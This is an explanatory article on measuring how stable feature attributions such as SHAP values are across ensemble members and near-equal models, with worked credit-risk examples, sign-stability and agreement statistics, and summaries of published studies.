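# Measuring whether feature attributions stay stable across ensemble members: sign stability, attribution variance and explanation entropy

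## Feature attributions and why equally good models give different ones

A feature attribution is a number that an explanation method assigns to one input variable, or feature, of a predictive model to measure how far that feature's value moved a particular prediction up or down. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies rely on attributions to justify decisions based on models too complicated to read directly, and some regulations require lenders to give rejected applicants reasons. But an attribution describes only one model, and a dataset rarely determines a single best model. Several models can predict equally well and still have different attributions for the same prediction. Measures of attribution stability quantify these differences.

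### One applicant, three features

Suppose a lender's model predicts the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. It predicts 20% on average for past applicants and 35% for one new applicant. The model uses three features: income, debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments) and length of credit history. An attribution method splits the 15-point gap among them, and might give income +12 points, the debt ratio +4 and credit history −1. The sign shows whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, and the absolute value shows by how much. Here, a low income raised the predicted risk and a long credit history lowered it slightly.

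There are many ways to make such a split, and much of the work on stability uses SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The players are now the features, and the payoff is the gap between this prediction and the average one. Let F be the set of features, and let v(S) be the prediction one would expect from knowing only the features in the subset S. The attribution of feature j is then

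$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly those in S come before j. So the formula gives the change in the expected prediction when j is revealed, averaged over all orders of revealing the features one at a time.

Suppose a model predicts an applicant's risk, in percent, as 10 + 8L + 4H + 16LH, where L is 1 for a low income, H is 1 for a high debt ratio, and each is 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have a low income, half have a high debt ratio, and the two are independent. With neither feature known, the expected prediction is 10 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 20. If only the low income is known, it is 10 + 8 + 2 + 8 = 28, and if only the high debt ratio is known, it is 10 + 4 + 4 + 8 = 26. For an applicant with both, the model predicts 38.

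| Order of revealing | Change due to income | Change due to debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 28 − 20 = 8 | 38 − 28 = 10 |
| Debt ratio first | 38 − 26 = 12 | 26 − 20 = 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 8 |

The two attributions add up to 18, the difference between 20 and 38. The order matters only because of the interaction term 16LH. A linear model with independent features has no such term, and the attribution of feature j is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, $w_j(x_j - E[X_j])$.

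Lundberg and Lee also justified this split by showing that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values add up to the prediction, assign zero to a missing feature, and never lower a feature's attribution when its contribution grows. Computing them exactly requires a pass over 2^(d−1) subsets for each of d features, so general-purpose software approximates them by sampling. For tree-based models, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gave an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

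LIME and integrated gradients are two other common methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near one input and uses the coefficients as attributions. Integrated gradients averages the slope of the model's output with respect to a feature along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the change in that feature along the line.

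### Local attributions and global importance

All the attributions so far are local, meaning that each concerns one input, and they have signs. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) distinguishes them from global importance, which describes a model's behaviour over an entire dataset. A common way to compute global importance, which Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) use in *The Attribution Impossibility*, is to average the absolute values of a feature's attributions over all inputs. If income gets +12 for one applicant and −12 for another, its global importance over the two is 12. Because this discards the signs, a global ranking cannot show that a feature's attributions for the same applicant have opposite signs in two models.

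Averaging local attributions into global importance also smooths out differences between models. Caraker and colleagues argue that retraining should change local attributions at least as much, on average, as it changes global importance. A stable global ranking is therefore rather weak evidence that the attributions for any single applicant are stable.

### Ensembles, seeds and near-equal models

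An ensemble is a model that combines the outputs of several component models, usually by averaging or voting. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees. Each tree trains on its own bootstrap sample (rows drawn from the training data with replacement) and considers a random subset of the features at each split. Gradient boosting, which the XGBoost library implements, also combines trees but trains them in sequence, each one to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Neural networks can form ensembles too. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks for each of five financial datasets and built ensembles from samples of them.

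Those 1,000 networks differed only in their random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In a neural network, the seed can control the starting weights, the order of the training examples and which units are randomly switched off at each training step (a technique called dropout). Repeating the same training procedure on the same data with a new seed usually produces a different model with about the same accuracy. But when Caraker and colleagues ran XGBoost on all rows and columns, 50 different seeds gave 50 identical rankings, because nothing in the procedure was random.

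Near-equal models are models for the same task whose accuracies are practically indistinguishable. Together they are called the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) defines the set as every model f with L(f) ≤ L* + ε, where L(f) is the model's error on held-out data, L* is the smallest error any model in the class achieves, and ε is a small tolerance. Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks and kept those whose error was within ε of the lowest in the pool. This captures only the models their training procedure happens to reach.

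*Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) uses a looser test that is closer to what a lender faces. It counts two models as equivalent if one cannot justify choosing either over the other. It separates models that differ only in the seed from a wider group that also differs in type and settings, and the choice between such groups affects the results considerably.

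### How two models can share a prediction and split the credit differently

Income and the debt-to-income ratio are natural candidates for trouble, because income is the denominator of the ratio. Let a be how far an applicant's income lies below the average, b how far the debt ratio lies above it, and c how far the length of credit history lies above it, each in standard deviations. Consider two models of default risk in percent:

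- Model 1: 20 + 12a + 4b − c
- Model 2: 20 + 4a + 12b − c

For an applicant with a = b = c = 1, both models predict 35. The linear formula above gives attributions of +12 for income and +4 for the debt ratio under Model 1, and +4 for income and +12 for the debt ratio under Model 2.

The two models' predictions differ by 8(a − b). If a and b have correlation r, the standard deviation of that difference is $8\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, which is 11.3 points for uncorrelated features, 3.6 points at r = 0.9 and 1.6 points at r = 0.98. At r = 0.98 the attributions still differ by 8 points, but the predictions are so close that few test sets could show a measurable difference in accuracy.

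The linear formula assumes independent features, which is false here. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected prediction given the known features, so a low income already implies a high debt ratio. Under that definition, with r = 0.98 and a linear relation between a and b, Model 1 gives 8.08 for income and 7.92 for the debt ratio, while Model 2 gives 7.92 for income and 8.08 for the debt ratio. The models now nearly agree on the sizes but still rank the two features in opposite order. Common estimators such as Kernel SHAP fill in unknown features from background data without regard to the known ones, which corresponds to using the linear formula.

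Attributions can also reverse sign, as Brunet and colleagues showed for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The models that perform almost as well as the best one form an ellipsoid around it, and a feature's range of possible weights widens as its correlation with another feature grows. If its best weight is close to zero, the range includes both signs. A large weight can vary a lot without changing sign.

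Correlation alone does not make the order of two features arbitrary. Caraker and colleagues, who prove a general theorem about correlated features, open with this same pair and suggest that income and the debt ratio could each rank higher in roughly half of all retrained models. Their own tests showed much less instability. On synthetic credit data with a correlation of 0.99 between the two, retraining reversed their order 8% of the time, and on real Lending Club loans, which contain three correlated pairs of features, they found no unstable pair. Their explanation is that two features must be both correlated and about equally important before their order becomes arbitrary. In the Lending Club data, for example, a borrower's age contributes three times as much as the length of credit history. The even split in their introduction is best read as a limiting case.

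### How often near-equal models disagree

Equally good models can give different attributions even when they are not linear. A test score depends only on a model's outputs, averaged over many inputs, whereas a local attribution depends on how the output for one input would change if a feature took another value. That change depends on the model's shape around the input and sometimes far from it, which training constrains much less tightly than the score. Brunet and colleagues illustrated this with 200 small networks that differed only in the seed. They kept the best 3%, all between 93.3% and 93.6% accurate. At some inputs, these networks made very similar predictions, but their gradients (the slopes of the output in each feature's direction) pointed in very different directions.

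For each of three datasets of credit and insurance risk, they then trained 1,224 models of several types and kept the 36 with the best validation scores. Separately, they trained the best configuration 100 times, changing only the seed. For 1,000 held-out applicants, they measured how the attributions changed when one model was swapped for another from the same group. The three strongest features, signs included, differed with a probability above 35% in every setting, and above 50% in two thirds of them. The probability that at least one of the top three features changed sign varied far more. On the credit card data, with the average applicant as the reference point, it was 46.6% among the 36 best models but 7.9% among the seed-only reruns. The 36 also differed in their training rows, so model type alone cannot account for the gap.

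Disagreement in predictions only partly indicated disagreement in explanations. On two of the datasets, uncertainty about an applicant's prediction had almost no correlation with agreement about the explanation. On the third, the correlation was weak to moderate.

Models can also give different attributions when they make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of five models across 24 datasets, using only inputs where all five predicted the same class. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5 (on a scale where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation). The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The lower average may partly reflect unequal quality, since logistic regression had an average accuracy of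 0.792, compared with 0.827 for XGBoost.

Thackshanaramana also reports perfect agreement between XGBoost models that differ only in the seed, and concludes that training noise explains none of the effect. That conclusion is doubtful because the models reportedly used default settings, under which XGBoost trains on every row and column, so the reruns were probably copies of one model.

Equally good models can also give attributions that hardly differ. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), 27 near-equal models from two families shared the same top feature on practically every input of a wine-quality dataset, but this result appears to concern LIME. Under SHAP, the top features still differed in 10–12% of cases. According to the paper, LIME's linear approximations tend to give the same dominant feature whatever the model. Agreement can therefore come from the explanation method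 as well as from the models.

### The attribution table

An attribution table compares the attributions that several models give for one applicant. Each model is a member, and there are M of them. The table for an input x has a row for each member and a column for each of the d features, and the entry $\phi_{mj}$ is the attribution that member m gives to feature j. The table below is for the applicant above, with M = 5 and d = 3, in percentage points of predicted risk. Members 1 and 2 are the two linear models of the example, with attributions from the linear formula. The other three are invented near-equal models.

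| Member | Income | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 | +4 | −1 | +15 |
| 2 | +4 | +12 | −1 | +15 |
| 3 | +5 | +8 | +2 | +15 |
| 4 | +8 | +6 | +1 | +15 |
| 5 | +6 | +10 | −1 | +15 |

Each row is one model's complete explanation, and each column shows how one feature's attribution varies across the models. All five members predict 35% from a base of 20%, so every row adds up to 15 points. In real tables the sums vary somewhat, because near-equal models seldom agree exactly on a single input. Income and the debt ratio always have positive attributions, but the sizes vary widely. Income has the largest attribution in rows 1 and 4, and the debt ratio has the largest in the others. The attribution for credit history changes sign between models, though it is never larger than 2 points in either direction.

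Attributions should differ between ensemble members only because the members differ, but sampled SHAP values can also vary between runs on the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant, Alice, whose loan a single trained model refuses. One run of the explainer ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and application ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest, because the explainer drew different background rows to stand in for the unknown features. Brunet and colleagues avoided this by using the same samples for every model, so that two models with identical outputs everywhere would also have identical attributions.

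## Which models are compared: new seeds, resampled data and sub-ensembles

Every measure computed from an attribution table depends on which models the table includes. Caraker and colleagues measured how often retraining reverses the order of importance of two features (the flip rate) and called a pair unstable if its flip rate exceeded 10%. They first trained 50 XGBoost models on the same data with different seeds, letting each tree use a random sample of the rows, and found 67 unstable pairs. When they fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, they found 45. When they used all rows and columns, changing the seed produced identical models, so no pairs were unstable. Any of these counts could be reported as the instability of XGBoost's explanations.

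A stability figure therefore means little without a statement of what differed between the members and what stayed fixed. The usual choices are these:

| Members | What differs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Models retrained with new seeds | Randomness in training | Would rerunning the training on the same data change the explanation? |
| Models trained on resampled data | The training rows, and often the seed | Would a different sample of past applicants change it? |
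| Single trees of a forest | The tree | How much do the forest's parts differ? |
| Sub-ensembles of k trees | Which k trees contribute | Would another forest of k trees from the same data give the same explanation? |
| Models of different classes | The type of model | Would another reasonable choice of model change it? |

### New seeds on the same data

The starting weights, the order of the training examples and the dropout pattern affect a neural network's attributions to different degrees. For each of five datasets, Apicella and colleagues compared pools of networks that differed in only one of these sources of randomness with a pool that differed in all three. Using four attribution methods, they measured how much the strongest features overlapped between pairs of near-equal networks that predicted the same class for an input. On the three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights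 generally gave the lowest overlap, and changing all three sources gave similarly low overlap. Changing only the order of the examples or the dropout pattern gave higher overlap. A test that holds the starting weights fixed will therefore tend to make attributions look more stable than full retraining would.

The same experiment shows that the number of near-equal models is a poor guide to how much their attributions disagree. On the tabular data, new starting weights spread the networks' accuracies more widely, so fewer networks came within a given tolerance of the best, but those networks' attributions agreed less. The differences between sources of variation were much weaker on the two image datasets. Apicella and colleagues used small fully connected networks for the tabular data and a convolutional network for the images, so they cannot tell whether the data or the architecture weakened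 the differences.

An earlier study, *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022), found no such difference between sources. It retrained models after changing the seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate, then trained a simple classifier to tell from an attribution which of two models had produced it. The consistency score is 100% if the classifier does no better than chance and 0% if it is always right. Networks that detect fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays scored about 33%. On images of handwritten digits, networks scored between 0% and 22%, while support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, scored 94%. This high score is unsurprising because training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so every run should reach practically the same solution.

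Watson and colleagues concluded that networks are about equally sensitive to all the changes they made, but the overlap results of Apicella and colleagues are better evidence on which source matters most. Most of the digit networks Watson and colleagues tested scored below 10%, which leaves little room for one source to look worse than another. The score can also be near zero when the attributions differ only slightly, because a classifier can separate two models by a small difference that recurs in every input.

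### Resampled data

A lender's past applicants are one sample of the people who might have applied. Training each ensemble member on its own bootstrap sample imitates drawing a new sample of applicants. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ranks features using members trained this way. It computes each member's SHAP values only on its out-of-bag rows, which are the rows that member did not train on.

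In a bootstrap sample of n draws from n rows, the chance of missing a particular row is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 36.8% for large n, so each model trains on about 63.2% of the distinct rows. An applicant from the original data is out of bag for only about 37 models in 100, so an attribution table restricted to those models has about 37 rows for that applicant. Xiang and colleagues suggest that 10 resamples can often replace 1,000, which would leave fewer than four rows on average. That matters less for their own score, which sums each feature's absolute attributions over many inputs. A new applicant has a row for every model, since none of them trained on that applicant's data.

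Resampling can change explanations without changing accuracy. On a small dataset of gene measurements for classifying cancers, Xiang and colleagues show three train-test splits that produce models with perfect scores but different top-ranked genes. Some resampled models may also not use a feature at all. In a tree-based model, a feature that is never used for a split has an attribution of exactly zero. In a simulation with 10 informative features among 1,000, two of the weaker informative features had zero importance in 28% and 37% of the resampled models. Zero has no sign, so any measure of sign agreement needs a rule for handling it.

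Many studies change the data and the seed together. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, gave each of 20 replications its own train-test split and its own training seed. Their results show the combined effect of both changes, so readers cannot tell how much of the variation comes from the seed. *Explainable AI for phishing URL detection* uses the same seed for every random step and states that its results vary only with the partition of the data.

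Caraker and colleagues tested the effects of changing the seed and changing the data separately. They conclude that changing the data causes comparable or greater instability, but only the largest flip rate was higher when the data changed (51% against 47%). Changing the data produced fewer unstable pairs than changing the seed (45 against 67), and the models' rankings agreed better on average.

Changing the split causes a further problem for global importance, because each model's importance scores then come from different test inputs. Caraker and colleagues checked this on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They found 162 unstable pairs when each seed had a new split, and 102 when all 50 models shared the same training and test rows. They attribute about 63% of the instability (102 out of 162) to the models and the rest to the test sets. However, a new split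 also changes the training rows, so some of the extra 60 pairs may be due to that instead. An attribution table for one applicant avoids the test-set problem, because all members' attributions are for the same input.

### Single trees and sub-ensembles

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but a random forest already contains hundreds of models to compare. If every tree treats unknown features the same way, the forest's Shapley values are the average of its trees' Shapley values, just as its prediction is the average of their predictions. The attribution from a sub-ensemble of k trees is therefore the mean of k single-tree attributions.

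Suppose the single-tree attributions of one feature are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The attribution of a k-tree sub-ensemble then has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, and the chance that it is positive is

$$P(\text{positive}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table below takes μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.10. Its last column adds a second source of variation: the mean itself differs between training samples, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

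| Trees per member | Standard deviation, same data | Chance of a positive sign, same data | Chance of a positive sign, new data each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 58% | 58% |
| 25 | 0.020 | 84% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 98% | 81% |
| 400 | 0.005 | over 99.9% | 83% |

With single trees as members, the feature's attribution is almost as likely to be negative as positive, but forests of 100 trees grown from the same data would give it a positive sign 98% of the time. Sign agreement among small members therefore understates the stability of the full forest. The spread also depends on k, the number of trees per member: for the same feature and data, the variance across 25-tree members is four times the variance across 100-tree members. To measure how stable a 100-tree forest is, one should compare members of 100 trees.

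Adding trees cannot remove the variation that comes from the data. In the last column, the chance of a positive sign never exceeds 84%, however large the forest. High agreement among large sub-ensembles shows that the forest has enough trees to give a stable attribution for this training set, but another training set could still reverse the sign.

The formula also assumes that every member has its own trees. In practice, people usually draw sub-ensembles from one existing forest, and the draws overlap. If the forest has T trees and each member uses k of them without repetition, the variance is

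$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\cdot\frac{T-k}{T-1}$$

where σ² is now the variance among those T trees. Members with 80 of 100 trees have a standard deviation of 0.005, less than half the 0.011 of members with 80 fresh trees each. At k = T all members are the same forest and agree perfectly. Large overlapping sub-ensembles thus overstate how well a retrained forest would agree with the original. Some methods keep every tree and give each one a random weight, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over shares that add up to one), which also reuses the same trees.

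*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) uses a much stricter test than random draws. From 1,000 trained trees, it considers all forests that contain at least 798 of them, a minimum derived from a tolerance on prediction error, and accepts a statement about feature order only if it holds in every such forest. The test is strict because it includes the least favourable selection, even though any two of these forests share at least 596 trees. In the example above, removing the 202 trees with the highest attributions would lower the mean from 0.02 to about −0.015. Applied to signs, the same rule would reject a feature whose mean attribution is positive in nearly every random selection of 798 trees.

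None of this applies to the individual trees of a boosted model. Each tree corrects the earlier trees instead of modeling the task itself, so its attributions explain only that correction.

### Different classes of model

Comparing a forest with a neural network or a logistic regression tests the lender's choice of model. Balfaqih and Arief made this kind of comparison for models that predict whether a medical shipment travels by air or by surface. They compared the models' five most important features using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. It averaged 0.44 across model classes, or about three shared features out of five. Across retrained copies of the same model, it was 0.76 to 0.80 for tree ensembles but only 0.38 for a baseline neural network. Some of the disagreement between model classes may reflect differences in quality,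 since mean accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8% and the random forest was reliably better than the linear and neural models.

### Separating model variation from explainer noise

The explainer's sampling, as in Alice's case, adds to the differences between rows. If the models' exact attributions have variance $s_m^2$ and repeated runs of the explainer on one model have variance $s_e^2$, a table with one independent run per model has a column variance of $s_m^2 + s_e^2$. Suppose every model has an exact attribution of +0.5 points for credit history, and the explainer adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. About 31% of the rows would then have negative attributions, although the models agree completely. Averaging $R$ runs per model reduces the explainer's variance to $s_e^2/R$.

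Hwang and colleagues compare the two kinds of variation with what they call a dual-seed protocol. One seed controls the training of the model, and another controls the draw of background rows. They change the model seed with the explainer's settings fixed, then change the explainer seed with the model fixed. Each arm has five runs, which gives ten pairs of explanations per input. They applied this to decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two types of neural network on four datasets:

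| Dataset | Rows | Features | Larger source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Usually the model |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Usually the model |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | The explainer |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | The explainer |

A plausible reason is that more training data makes retrained models more alike, while a background sample of 100 rows stays just as noisy. If so, the result for large datasets depends on the size of that sample. For a transformer network on Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600.

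Hwang and colleagues do not claim that dataset size causes the switch, and their four datasets could not show that it does, because they also differ in subject and class balance. They also did not run every model seed with every explainer seed, so they cannot show whether some models are noisier to explain than others. The explainer seed does not control the random choice of which feature subsets to evaluate. Kernel SHAP could evaluate every subset when there were 8 or 10 features, but German Credit has 65,536 subsets and the budget was 1,024, so noise from this choice may enter both arms there.

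Caraker and colleagues ran a similar control on the breast cancer data, which has only 569 rows. They explained one fixed neural network 20 times, drawing new background rows each time. With 50 background rows, 47 of the 435 feature pairs (11%) were unstable, and with 200, 18 pairs (4%) were. Across 20 retrained networks, 380 pairs (87%) were unstable. Worst perimeter and worst area, the two measurements most strongly affected in their XGBoost tests, never changed order in the reruns of one network but changed order in 40% of comparisons between retrained networks.

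Model variation clearly dominates here, as it usually did on the small datasets of Hwang and colleagues. But the ratio of about eight to one may not hold for a single applicant, because Caraker and colleagues ranked features by global importance, and averaging over many inputs can smooth out some of the explainer's noise. Some of the 87% may also come from changing test sets, since their general set-up gives each seed its own split.

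Exact SHAP values for trees have no sampling noise. For other models, using the same samples for every ensemble member, as Brunet and colleagues did, makes the result depend on that one draw. Repeating the explanation on a fixed model with new samples shows how much the draw matters, and this takes little time for one applicant. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 applicants once, or roughly ten seconds each.

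## Sign stability: how often the members agree on direction

A lender that explains a rejection mostly reports directions, for example that a low income counted against the applicant and a long credit history counted in their favour. These reasons are reliable only if near-equal models agree on the signs. In the attribution table above, income and the debt ratio have positive attributions in all five members. The attributions for credit history are −1, −1, +2, +1 and −1, so it lowers the predicted risk in three members and raises it in two.

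### Three rules for one column

Let p be the share of members that give a feature a positive attribution, and suppose for now that no attribution is exactly zero. Sign stability is the share of members with the most common sign, max(p, 1−p). For credit history, p is 0.4, so its sign stability is 60%.

Pair agreement is the share of member pairs that have the same sign. Five members form ten pairs. For credit history, the three negative members make three matching pairs and the two positive members make one, so pair agreement is 40%. With k positive signs among M members, the formula is

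$$\text{pair agreement} = \frac{k(k-1) + (M-k)(M-k-1)}{M(M-1)}$$

Two members drawn at random from an unlimited supply of models would disagree with probability 2p(1−p). At p = 0.4 that is 48%, but 60% of the pairs in the table disagree. The table's figure is higher because it excludes pairs of a member with itself, and the gap shrinks as M grows.

The strictest rule is to require unanimity. *Partial Order in Chaos* reports a feature's direction only if every sufficiently accurate model agrees on it. It then ranks only the features that pass by size. Income and the debt ratio would pass among these five members, but credit history would fail.

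The table below shows what each rule gives for independent members, depending on the true share of positive signs.

| Share positive | Sign stability | Pair agreement | All 5 agree | All 20 agree | All 100 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 17% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

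Sign stability, pair agreement and the entropy of the signs all depend only on p, so they always rank features in the same order. Unanimity also depends on the number of members. A feature whose sign 98% of models agree on will probably pass a unanimity test with 20 members and fail with 100. Requiring unanimity makes most sense when one can check a whole set of models, as *Partial Order in Chaos* does, instead of a sample.

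One advantage of unanimity over majority agreement is that every member has the full set of unanimous signs. Suppose ten members explain a prediction with ten features, and each member disagrees with the majority on a different feature. Every feature then has a sign stability of 90%, but no member has the majority sign on all ten, so an explanation built from the majority signs would describe none of the models.

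None of the three rules uses the sizes of the attributions. The most common sign for credit history is negative, but its five attributions add up to zero. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case with three combined explanation methods. If the methods give a feature attributions of v, v and −2v, the average is zero, even though the feature is relevant under every method.

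Models with similar predictions can have attributions with different signs. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that for any two-class classifier there is another that assigns every input to the same class but has practically arbitrary gradients everywhere except near the decision boundary, so nearly all its gradients could point the opposite way. The theorem requires only the predicted classes to match. Two models that gave the same probability for every possible input would also have the same gradients. Real networks fall between these extremes. When Black and colleagues plotted the gradients of several retrained networks for one applicant in the German Credit data, some features had positive gradients in some networks and negative gradients in others.

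### Zeros and near-zeros

An attribution of exactly zero has no sign, and sparse models produce many of them. Suppose ten members give a feature four positive attributions, one negative and five zeros. The score then depends on the treatment of the zeros:

| Treatment of zeros | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% positive, based on five members |
| Count them against both signs | 40% positive |
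| Treat zero as a third sign | 50% zero |
| Count everything not above zero as negative | 60% negative |

The last treatment is a programming mistake, and an easy one to make. It reverses the direction of the result.

If zeros are left out, sign stability measures only whether the models that use the feature agree on its direction. Counting zeros against both signs suits a lender better, because a statement that income raised the risk is false for a model that ignored income. In the simulation by Xiang and colleagues described above, one informative feature had zero importance in 37% of the resampled models, so its sign stability could not exceed 63% under this stricter treatment. Reporting the share of zeros separately lets readers apply either treatment.

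Some attributions are zero because of how the data encode a category. A loan purpose with four options usually becomes four columns, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Vascotto and colleagues used three methods for neural networks, including integrated gradients, that give zero attribution to any input that is zero. With these methods, three of the four columns get zero attribution for every member, whether or not the models agree. To avoid this, Vascotto and colleagues merge the columns back into one before comparing explanations. SHAP values for these columns can be nonzero because SHAP compares the applicant with background data, so not having a certain loan purpose can raise or lower the prediction.

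Sign stability counts a change from +0.01 to −0.01 points as a full reversal, just like a change from +10 to −10. A dead zone avoids this by treating every attribution within a chosen distance of zero as neutral. With a dead zone of 1.5 points on either side of zero, only one of the five members has a non-neutral attribution for credit history, at +2. Sign stability is then 20% if the total includes the neutral members and 100% if it excludes them, although the 100% is based on a single member. It is probably most useful to report that four of the five members give credit history no material effect.

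The width matters as much as the treatment of neutral members. If neutral members count against both signs, the credit history column is 60% negative for any width below 1 point, 20% positive from 1 point up to just under 2, and entirely neutral from 2 points on. Anyone who picks the width after seeing the signs can choose the result. A lender could instead fix the width in advance as the smallest change in predicted risk that would matter to a decision, or base it on how much repeated runs of the explainer vary for one model. The members also need a common unit, because software often explains boosted trees in log-odds and random forests in probabilities, and a width of 0.01 means different things on the two scales.

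### How much agreement chance produces

Suppose the sign of a feature is a coin flip, so that half of all retrained models would make it positive. Five members split 3–2 with probability 20/32, split 4–1 with probability 10/32 and all agree with probability 2/32. The average sign stability is

$$\frac{20}{32}\times 0.6 + \frac{10}{32}\times 0.8 + \frac{2}{32}\times 1 = 0.69$$

Five members with random signs score 69% on average, and all five agree 1 time in 16. With an odd number of members and no zero attributions, the score is always above 50%. The 60% for credit history is the lowest score five members can produce.

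| Members | Average sign stability for a coin flip | Chance that all agree | Smallest majority significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 1 in 16 | none |
| 10 | 62% | 1 in 512 | 9 |
| 20 | 59% | 1 in 524,288 | 15 |
| 50 | 56% | practically zero | 33 |
| 100 | 54% | practically zero | 61 |

The meaning of a fixed cut-off therefore depends on the number of members. If each member's sign were a coin flip, at least 67% of members would agree in 38% of five-member tables but in only 12% of twenty-member tables. Pair agreement is easier to compare between studies because it would average 50% for any number of members.

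The number of features matters too. If a model had 20 features with independent coin-flip signs, all five members would agree on the signs of 1.25 of them on average. A list of features with unanimous signs would probably include at least one by chance.

The last column of the table comes from a two-sided binomial test, which gives the probability of a majority at least this large if the true share were 50%. Black and colleagues apply this test to predictions. Their selective ensembles take a vote among retrained networks and return the winning class only if the majority is significant at the 5% level, and otherwise abstain. Even a unanimous vote among five networks has a p-value of 1/16, or 6.3%, so ensembles of five abstained on every input. Ensembles of ten networks trained from different seeds abstained on 29% of German Credit applicants, and ensembles of twenty abstained on 16.5%. A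 lender could apply the same rule to signs and report a direction only when the majority passes the test.

A confidence interval for p is more informative than a pass or fail. The usual textbook interval fails when all members agree, because it then has zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2M} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{M} + \dfrac{z^2}{4M^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{M}}$$

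Here $\hat p$ is the share of positive signs among the M members, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For credit history, with two positive signs out of five, the interval for p runs from 12% to 77%, so the data hardly restrict p. For income, with five out of five, it runs from 57% to 100%. An exact binomial interval is somewhat wider and starts at 48%. It therefore includes 50%, which is consistent with the test, where five members can never rule out a coin flip. If 18 of 20 members are positive, the Wilson interval is 70% to 97%, and if 90 of 100 are, it is 83% to 94%.

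All these calculations assume that the members are independent draws from the models one wants to describe. Overlapping sub-ensembles of one forest don't meet this assumption because they share trees.

### Agreement across members and agreement across applicants

Sign stability compares a feature's sign across models for the same applicant. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, measured something different: how consistent a feature's sign is across applicants for a single credit-risk model, which combines four boosted-tree models and a neural network. They computed SHAP values for 100 applicants and measured how often each feature had its most common sign. The share was 79% for the loan's size relative to income, 76% for the loan grade, 59% for the loan amount and only 53% for income.

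With 100 applicants, a coin flip would average 54%, so the figure for income is what chance would produce. Pratama and Tseng call the sign unstable. They also point out that some of the variation may be legitimate, because the effect of income can depend on the size of the loan. Suppose a model predicts risk, in percent, as 20 − 10I + 4P + 16IP, where I is 1 for a high income and P is 1 for a large loan. Half of all applicants have a high income, half want a large loan, and the two are independent. The average prediction is 21%, and the Shapley values for income are as follows:

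| Applicant | Predicted risk | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|
| High income, small loan | 10% | −3 |
| High income, large loan | 30% | +1 |
| Low income, small loan | 20% | +3 |
| Low income, large loan | 24% | −1 |

Two applicants with the same high income have attributions of opposite sign. The most common sign holds for only 50% of applicants. But if every ensemble member had learned this formula, they would all agree on the sign for every applicant.

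The credit-risk result does not require an interaction. Under the linear formula given earlier, a feature's attribution has one sign for applicants above the average and the opposite sign for those below it. If incomes were spread evenly around the average, income's attribution would have the same sign for only 50% of applicants, even in a perfectly stable model. A yes-or-no feature that applies to a fifth of applicants would have the same sign for 80% of them. Pratama and Tseng report 79% for the feature that marks business-venture loans, which may mostly reflect how many applicants gave that purpose.

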